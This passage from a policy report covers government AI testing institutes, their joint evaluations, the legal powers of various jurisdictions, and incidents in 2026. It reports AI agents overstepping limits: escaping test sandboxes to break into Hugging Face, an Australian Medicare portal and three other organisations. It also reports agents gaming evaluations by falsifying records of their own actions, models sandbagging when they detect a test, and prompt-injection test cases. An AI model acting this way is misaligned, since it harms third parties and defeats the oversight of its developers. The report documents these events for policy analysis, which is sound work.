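A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task.

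The retest also shows how quickly a result goes out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold a year. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Nobody yet knows whether this is the start of a faster trend or a single jump. A developer that keeps training a model after the institute tests it may release a noticeably different one.

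CAISI's published work is harder to compare. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but outsiders have seen few of the results. On 1 May it published a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, using nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. Anyone can download the model, so CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test it. Another competent laboratory could have run the same benchmarks, whereas a government tester adds most when it examines something outsiders cannot get.

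### Less publication in Washington

In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in *CAISI Letter*, which he sent to two of Trump's advisers. He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies themselves, and that CAISI had publicly exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, and publish where possible. Five months later CAISI was still not publishing, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

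Under the June order, officials must create a secret set of cyber tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the same person set and apply the standard, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the work. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers.

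The Trump administration finished designing its voluntary AI testing framework in August but did not immediately disclose what the framework would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November, officials refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

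There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to answer them, and a detailed account of a successful attack may help the next attacker. Canada's institute suggests a compromise, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain what a test was for and how they ran it, and withhold only the sensitive parts, such as questions about weapons. The British report on Mythos comes close to this, while the American scheme is much more secretive. The British report gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the weaknesses of the simulation, but no instructions for repeating the attack.

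### Whether it helps to have no powers

The argument for leaving institutes without legal powers is that developers then have less to lose by cooperating. If a tester could fine a developer or block a release, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve each request for access, and its engineers would hesitate to mention problems nobody had asked about. A company can more safely give an unfinished model with its safeguards removed to a tester who can only offer advice, and treat the results as free expert help.

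This seems to have partly worked. Five of the largest American developers have signed agreements with CAISI and often supply this kind of model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, they published documents listing several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. According to Transformer, the companies credited none to CAISI in these documents.

But testing with CAISI is just as voluntary as testing with the British institute, so its legal status cannot explain the difference. Funding and staffing are more likely reasons. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies could not mention because the testing was classified.

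Supporters can also point to the talent the institutes have attracted. Araujo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the British institute had hired some of the best AI safety experts in the world. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Technical people may prefer an organisation that does research to one that processes compliance forms. CAISI attracted Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, but by August 2026 Gold was describing him as a previous adviser. An institute not established by law can hire quickly, but a new administration can also quickly remove its leaders or its website. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

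Araujo and colleagues also report a worry that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Testers who need a company's permission to test its future models have some reason not to embarrass it. Outsiders would find it difficult to know how often testers soften their findings, because a softened finding looks the same to them as a truly reassuring one.

Cases in which an institute did not get access are much easier to document. In 2024 Britain was still waiting for several developers to provide the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. A more serious case came in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American officials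 had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British testers.

The institute with the larger budget and the stronger record on these models could therefore lose early access to them because a foreign government asked. Its good relations with the developers didn't protect it. A British law would have helped somewhat, since Parliament could forbid companies to sell an untested model in Britain. The companies would then have to choose between disobeying Washington and delaying their British release, and Britain is a much smaller market. Detection, which worried the early writers on AGI, was hardly a problem here because everyone knew that the models existed and who had made them.

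Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable temporarily. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model only days before. Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The department had expert testers and the power to stop a release, but no dependable way to use the testers' findings in deciding whether to stop one.

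### What full access cannot settle

Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Rost argues that full access to a model, including its weights (the numbers inside it) and training records, does not solve this problem. Testers can copy every weight, but nobody can yet interpret the weights well enough to predict reliably what the model will do in an untested situation.

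A model may behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere. It might follow instructions carefully because it recognises that it is being tested, or do worse than it could in a test of ability. Legal powers would not remove this difficulty, because a regulator who can compel a test would get the same unreliable result. Rost's comparison of six ways of governing AI can't establish how much of the weakness comes from this gap between testers and models and how much comes from badly designed institutions.

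Tests may underestimate a model's abilities even when it doesn't deliberately underperform. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the British institute expected it to do better with more. Somebody with a larger budget or better supporting software might get further than the testers did. An ability score is therefore best read as a minimum, although a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the maximum.

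Singapore's institute says testing is also difficult because people rarely use a model by itself. They use a product in which the model can search the web, run programs or read a company's files, and a model that is harmless by itself may be dangerous in some products. The institute recommends building realistic test environments and scoring both the result and how the system reached it. This takes longer, and there are far more products to test than models.

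A test also becomes less useful once a model solves it. After Mythos solved both British simulations, the institute could no longer use them to tell a very capable model from an even more capable one. The institute had expected this and was planning to test models on networks with active monitoring and human or software defenders. Harder tests cost more to build, and a model that improves every few months may soon solve those too.

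France's INESIA advises evaluators with limited time and money to first settle which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and what result would change it. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium is the secret American threshold, but the only consequence of exceeding it is that a developer may volunteer the model for review. No government told Anthropic in advance what score on The Last Ones would be too high, so the company decided for itself that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

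## The international network of institutes

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, as they had promised at the Seoul summit. The institutes linked up partly to make their results comparable, since a score from British testers on a hacking test is of little use to another government unless its own testers would have got roughly the same result. They also wanted to avoid each having to invent the same methods.

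The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement of intent and were candidates, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would be the last of the initial members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China attended the Bletchley summit but is not a member, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. China therefore has no say in how the Network designs its tests, although it is the government most likely to distrust an American test result.

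In their mission statement, the members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise". They agreed to work together on safety research, methods for testing models, interpreting the results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also listed six qualities of a good risk assessment, including that it should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. The list does not set a maximum level of risk, so a developer could meet all six and still release a dangerous model.

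The United States was the Network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, left the Network's governance, structure and meeting schedule for members to discuss. In practice the Network works by consensus. Members publish the points they agree on as shared advice and list the others as open questions.

### Three joint tests

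The members have published three joint tests. Their main aim was to learn how to test models together, so the reasons the scores differed matter more than the scores themselves.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, not named |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages; hacking |
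| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| American part | Helped to lead and ran tests | Commented on the hacking results | None |

The first joint test was a trial run in which three institutes ran the same public benchmarks on the same model, Llama, and met every week to compare notes. They knew that Llama would answer most of the questions correctly, but they wanted to see whether three competent teams would get the same score.

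The American, British and Singaporean teams each tested the model on a set of primary-school maths problems, showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. It scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 per cent in the British one and 89.9 per cent in Singapore's. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then read each other's code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning and the ways their programs picked out its final answer. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

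The reading test included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The Americans had the model reason first and spent extra time improving their instructions. It scored 82.7 out of 100 in their test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. This time nobody had made a mistake. If governments had agreed on a threshold of 80, the same model would have scored above it in the American test and below it in the other two. The common thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would therefore have needed detailed testing instructions.

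The American team also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The network's members made language the main subject of their second test.

For that test they translated about 700 prompts from English into nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes such as money laundering, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers at the institutes checked the grades.

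In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the network's members report that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result for both models. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions anyway. Human reviewers were still needed to judge mixed answers like these. They disagreed with the automatic grader most often in Japanese, in 18.9 per cent of cases, so such disagreement was not confined to languages with little training data.

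Britain led a separate test of Mistral Large's hacking skills. The teams had agreed on their instructions in advance and all used Inspect, a British software tool, so they avoided much of the work they had faced in November to reconcile their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) against treating either part of the exercise as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

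The third and largest test covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

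The better of the two agents passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These rates do not separate dangerous agents from incompetent ones, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks broke down for technical reasons.

Canada's testers found that both agents seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. After looking at what the agents had done, the testers concluded that they were too clumsy in Farsi to carry the instructions out, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who had seen only the scores would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

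The automatic graders also did worse than before. They disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually too lenient. Some agents noticed that the test was a simulation. One of these agents invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

In the hacking part of the test, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two openly available models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Making the models' output more random worsened one model's results, but the analysis and the closing summary differ on which model it was. The testers warned that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit, and the following year Claude Mythos Preview was still improving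 at 100 million tokens.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of all three tests to identify what each institute did. Every institute that led a test also ran models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Neither Kenya nor Canada has any recorded model runs. Since Canada is a wealthy country, a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain this, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role. An institute that does not run models can read the transcripts and dispute the grades, but it relies on others to produce them.

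### The new name and the advice

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasized the removal of "safety". Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from the names of their own institutes that year, so political fashion probably played a part. But the new name is also more accurate, because the members had spent a year learning how to measure models and had never ruled on whether a model was safe.

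Britain became the Network's coordinator. Its government described the role as helping to shape the members' work on measurement. The role includes leading the drafting of shared advice, but it doesn't allow Britain to tell another institute what to test.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

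- decide what a test is for before they design it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance
- check the results for faults
- report each test separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- state how uncertain the results are
- consider different languages and cultures

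Most of this is ordinary good science, though the joint tests had shown how easily competent people can fall short of it.

The members left five questions open: whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how best to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

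The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks and have a computer grade the answers. One of its most useful recommendations is to divide the questions into three sets. The evaluator uses two to five questions to become familiar with the model, 70 to 80 per cent to improve the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only once, for the final score.

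Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions, and the model would get 60 per cent of them right however the instructions were worded. The evaluator uses 4 questions to explore, tries twenty versions of the instructions on another 146, and keeps the version with the highest score. On 146 questions, luck typically moves a score by about four points. If luck affects each version separately, the highest score will be about 68 per cent, even though that version is no better than the rest. Publishing that figure would overstate the model's ability by about eight points. With the same instructions, the model would score about 60 per cent on average on the 50 unused questions.

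A drawback of the method is that a score based on only 50 questions could easily be 14 points too high or too low. The members acknowledge that their percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

The document also addresses a problem from the first joint test, in which the American team improved its instructions more than the other teams did. The members now recommend that evaluators score all answers the same way. Evaluators may adapt the instructions to each model to find the most it can do, but the members ask them to record every change.

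The guidance leaves out the subjects a government would most need to understand before deciding whether to stop a release. It does not cover the strength of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, whether a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise, or how to interpret the results. The members say they may cover some of these later, and they plan to turn to agents next. Starting with the easiest kind of test is reasonable, but models are changing much faster than the Network publishes guidance.

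### Whether the United States withdrew

Two accounts of the Network from 2026 differ, and both are partly right. In February, NIST described the American institute, CAISI, as an active member that had hosted the San Diego meeting. In April, Rost wrote that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role was increasingly nominal.

American participation in the joint tests declined. The United States helped lead the first, only commented on part of the second, and took no part in the third, although the testers used hacking software that CAISI had written. But the Network had not published a fourth test by October 2026, so the United States had missed only one. "Withdrawn" is a strong word for this, because nobody knows whether the United States would have joined another test.

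The United States remained in the Network. The Australian Department of Industry (2025) lists it among those at the directors' meeting in July 2025, where members discussed the third test. Kenya, which had written some of the tasks, is not on the list. The United States then hosted the meeting in San Diego, and the Network's 2026 guidance draws more on a NIST document than on any other. Britain announced its new role as coordinator without mentioning the American host, and NIST's later account of the meeting omitted Britain's role.

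The United States appears to have moved from testing models with the other members to influencing the standards they use. NIST says it wants the Network's methods to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government can pursue those aims through a guidance document without showing anyone an unreleased model.

Rost's second claim, that coordination is nominal, is too harsh if it refers to methods, because the members have produced usable advice together since the third test. It is much more accurate about access to models. The United States and Britain both belong to the network, but in September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the British institute.

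### Unreleased models

Every model the Network has named in its joint tests was already publicly downloadable, so its members could work together without asking a developer's permission. Even so, they did not reveal which of the two models did worse in the second test, or name the models in the third.

The British and American institutes know far more than this because developers show them models before release. At the launch, members committed to share research, results and tools "as appropriate", which left each institute to decide what was appropriate. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way for the two institutes to decide. It is one researcher's proposal, not the Network's policy, but it explains well why so little information about unreleased models is likely to circulate.

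Thurnherr proposes that the two institutes freely share testing software, standards, definitions of AI incidents and advice on running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and, once a model is on sale, the results of earlier tests. By default they would not share test results before a model's release, access to the unreleased model, or company secrets such as the model's weights, though they might share some of these privately with a trusted ally.

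One reason is commercial. If an institute passes a developer's results to nine other governments and a rival learns about them, the developer may refuse to show the institute its next model, since access is voluntary. The other reason is security. A hostile government or a criminal group could learn from a leaked result which model is worth stealing, and a detailed description of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same.

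A legal right to test models would help with the commercial problem because, as Thurnherr notes, an institute that could compel a company to share information would depend less on the company's goodwill. This right would not prevent leaks, and an institute that obtained more secrets through legal powers would have more to protect.

Most members therefore learn about a dangerous ability only when the developer announces it or a better-informed institute chooses to tell them. By then, people in their countries may already be using the model. Members of the Network don't have to tell each other about a dangerous model, whereas IAEA inspectors must report a suspected violation.

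### What the Network can require

The Network cannot require anything of its members or of companies. Members don't have to take part in tests, share results, follow the guidance or act on findings, and the United States faced no penalty for missing the third test. Developers make their agreements with individual institutes and can ignore the Network. The Network has none of the five powers that oversight requires of its own, not even the power to demand information.

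The Network's methods could still gain legal force if a member with regulatory powers adopted them. The EU's AI Office is the obvious candidate because it is a regulator as well as a member. As the members note in their guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test. The joint tests showed how hard that standard is to meet and gave the Office's own testers practice in working toward it.

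## Legal powers over AI developers and the incidents of 2026

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, belongs to the Network as an evaluator, but it also has powers over developers that the British and American institutes lack. Those powers come from the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. One chapter deals with general-purpose models, and its strictest rules are for models that pose a "systemic risk".

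Goertzel and Pitt had doubted that anyone could write such a category into law. The EU used a numerical threshold, as the Americans had in their export controls. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can extend the category to a smaller model that seems unusually capable.

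### What the EU can order

Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused to sign it but must still comply with the Act.

The Office can demand documents if it doubts what a company has said. If the documents are insufficient, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and the developer has to give them access, if necessary to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a test by sending the Office a formal alert. If the test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall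 it. CAISI's testers have no comparable procedure for getting a decision on a worrying result.

A company that breaks the rules, withholds documents or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

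The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delays, mainly to the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but the proposal did not delay its powers over general-purpose models.

On paper, the EU has some form of all five powers that oversight requires, but they have important limits for frontier models. A developer does not need the Office's approval before a release, so the Office may start asking questions when millions of people are already using the model. A withdrawal applies only to the European market, so the company could keep training and using the same model in California. The Act also largely exempts a company's research and testing before it puts a model on sale.

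The AI Office's legal powers may still be more effective than a voluntary arrangement like the British institute's. American developers could keep new models from the British institute, as the White House asked, without breaking any British law. If they defied a formal request from the AI Office because the White House asked them to, they would risk a large fine in a much bigger market.

### American state laws, and none in Britain

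California's law on frontier models, SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). The maximum fine is about 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and negligible for the largest.

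SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The requirement covers models that a company has not released, which few other rules do. But the company carries out the assessment itself, and SB 53 gives California no right to test a model or to halt work on one.

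Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This kind requires no harm, but counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

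In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general can take a company to court, whereas British lawmakers who made a similar complaint about Google under the Seoul commitments could only write an open letter.

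New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban, which was the closest any American state had come to the power to stop a release. Illinois has also passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

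These laws may not last in their present form, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government has no law written for frontier models. It can improvise, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, but under export controls developers have little idea in advance of what would get a model withdrawn.

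Britain's government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not done so.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They promised that each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

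An outside auditor would improve on the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges its own models. Publicly traded companies also hire their own accountants, and that system works tolerably well, but falsifying company accounts is a crime, and in the United States a regulator inspects the accountants. Under the accord, an AI auditor who overlooked a serious weakness would face no similar penalty or inspection, and the reports go to the directors of the company being audited. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

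### Who has which power

The accord creates no public body with authority over developers. The table compares the EU's AI Office with the IAEA, the Network and the two largest institutes.

| Power | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | The Network | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To demand information | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from states that have signed agreements |
| To enter and test | Yes, through access to the model | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | No | Yes at declared sites; elsewhere a state can block it in practice |
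| To set binding requirements | In part: the Act sets the duties, and the Office can demand particular measures | No | No; it writes voluntary guidelines | No; it publishes advice | In part: accounting and reporting duties |
| To stop an activity | In part: a model's sale in the EU, but not its training | No | No, though its parent department has used export controls | No | No; the Security Council can order a halt |
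| To penalise | Yes, through fines | No | No | No | Only by withdrawing aid, materials and membership rights |

The Commission formally takes the biggest decisions listed in the AI Office's column, including those on fines and withdrawals. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto them, so in this respect the EU is better placed than the IAEA. But the IAEA's inspectors work in most countries, while the EU has authority over a market of 27 countries, and most of the leading developers are based outside it.

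### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents in what OpenAI thought was an isolated environment. They gained access to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

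Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, stopped the agents, announced the breach on 16 July and told law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own part in the attack only on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Its security staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

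OpenAI had missed better chances to intervene. According to its August technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have prompted an earlier response.

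No outside inspector had the authority to stop the tests. An inspector with that authority might have used it on 5 July. In describing its initial response, OpenAI names Hugging Face, a software supplier, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but no government body.

California's reporting rule did not apply. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The law's clause on deception seems a stronger basis for requiring a report, because METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the clause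 requires evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. One could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company is such evidence, but the emergency office evidently disagreed.

The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, twenty days after the attack ended. Even if they had begun earlier, they would have suited the case poorly, because the AI Act was written mainly for models on the market and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The AI Office has stronger grounds to ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part.

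The institutes had little to do with the case for the same reason. The British institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI cited the institute's results as evidence that models could sustain long, complicated attacks. That warning proved correct, but pre-deployment testing doesn't cover a model that nobody plans to deploy. Governments built their institutes on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous to outsiders when its developer releases it, but this prototype attacked another company during a test.

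### METR's six days

METR's visits to OpenAI were the nearest thing to an inspection. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts, and they describe the company as very forthcoming. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out.

OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation. It chose the period covered, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove anything from the report that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but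 used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed this access because its three investigators could not read so much material themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

In a footnote to the report, METR writes that it depends on good relations with companies, that it knew a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The footnote is a tester's own account of a kind of pressure that Araujo and colleagues had reported worries about in 2024.

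METR has since called for deeper investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. An investigator with a legal right of access could start one without worrying about whether the developer would invite it back.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack followed an earlier one in Australia. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

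OpenAI discovered the breach itself, but only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI first told someone in Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email said that a model had found a "security vulnerability" and that OpenAI saw no evidence of access to patients' records.

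Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived and three months after the breach.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 15 days of discovering the breach, as California requires for the worst incidents, the notice would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. A government could shorten that period only by requiring developers to monitor their agents as they run and checking that the developers comply.

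The Australian government also caused some of the delay. OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox and passed through an agency that mainly pays benefits before it reached the national institute, whereas an IAEA inspector's report has a fixed route to the Board. Australia's membership of the Network did not help, because developers have no duty to warn the Network.

Australia had no special powers over OpenAI to use in response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by how long OpenAI had taken to disclose it (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. António Guterres went further in November and asked governments to agree on independent international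 oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

### Anthropic's models and the British institute's own test

After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

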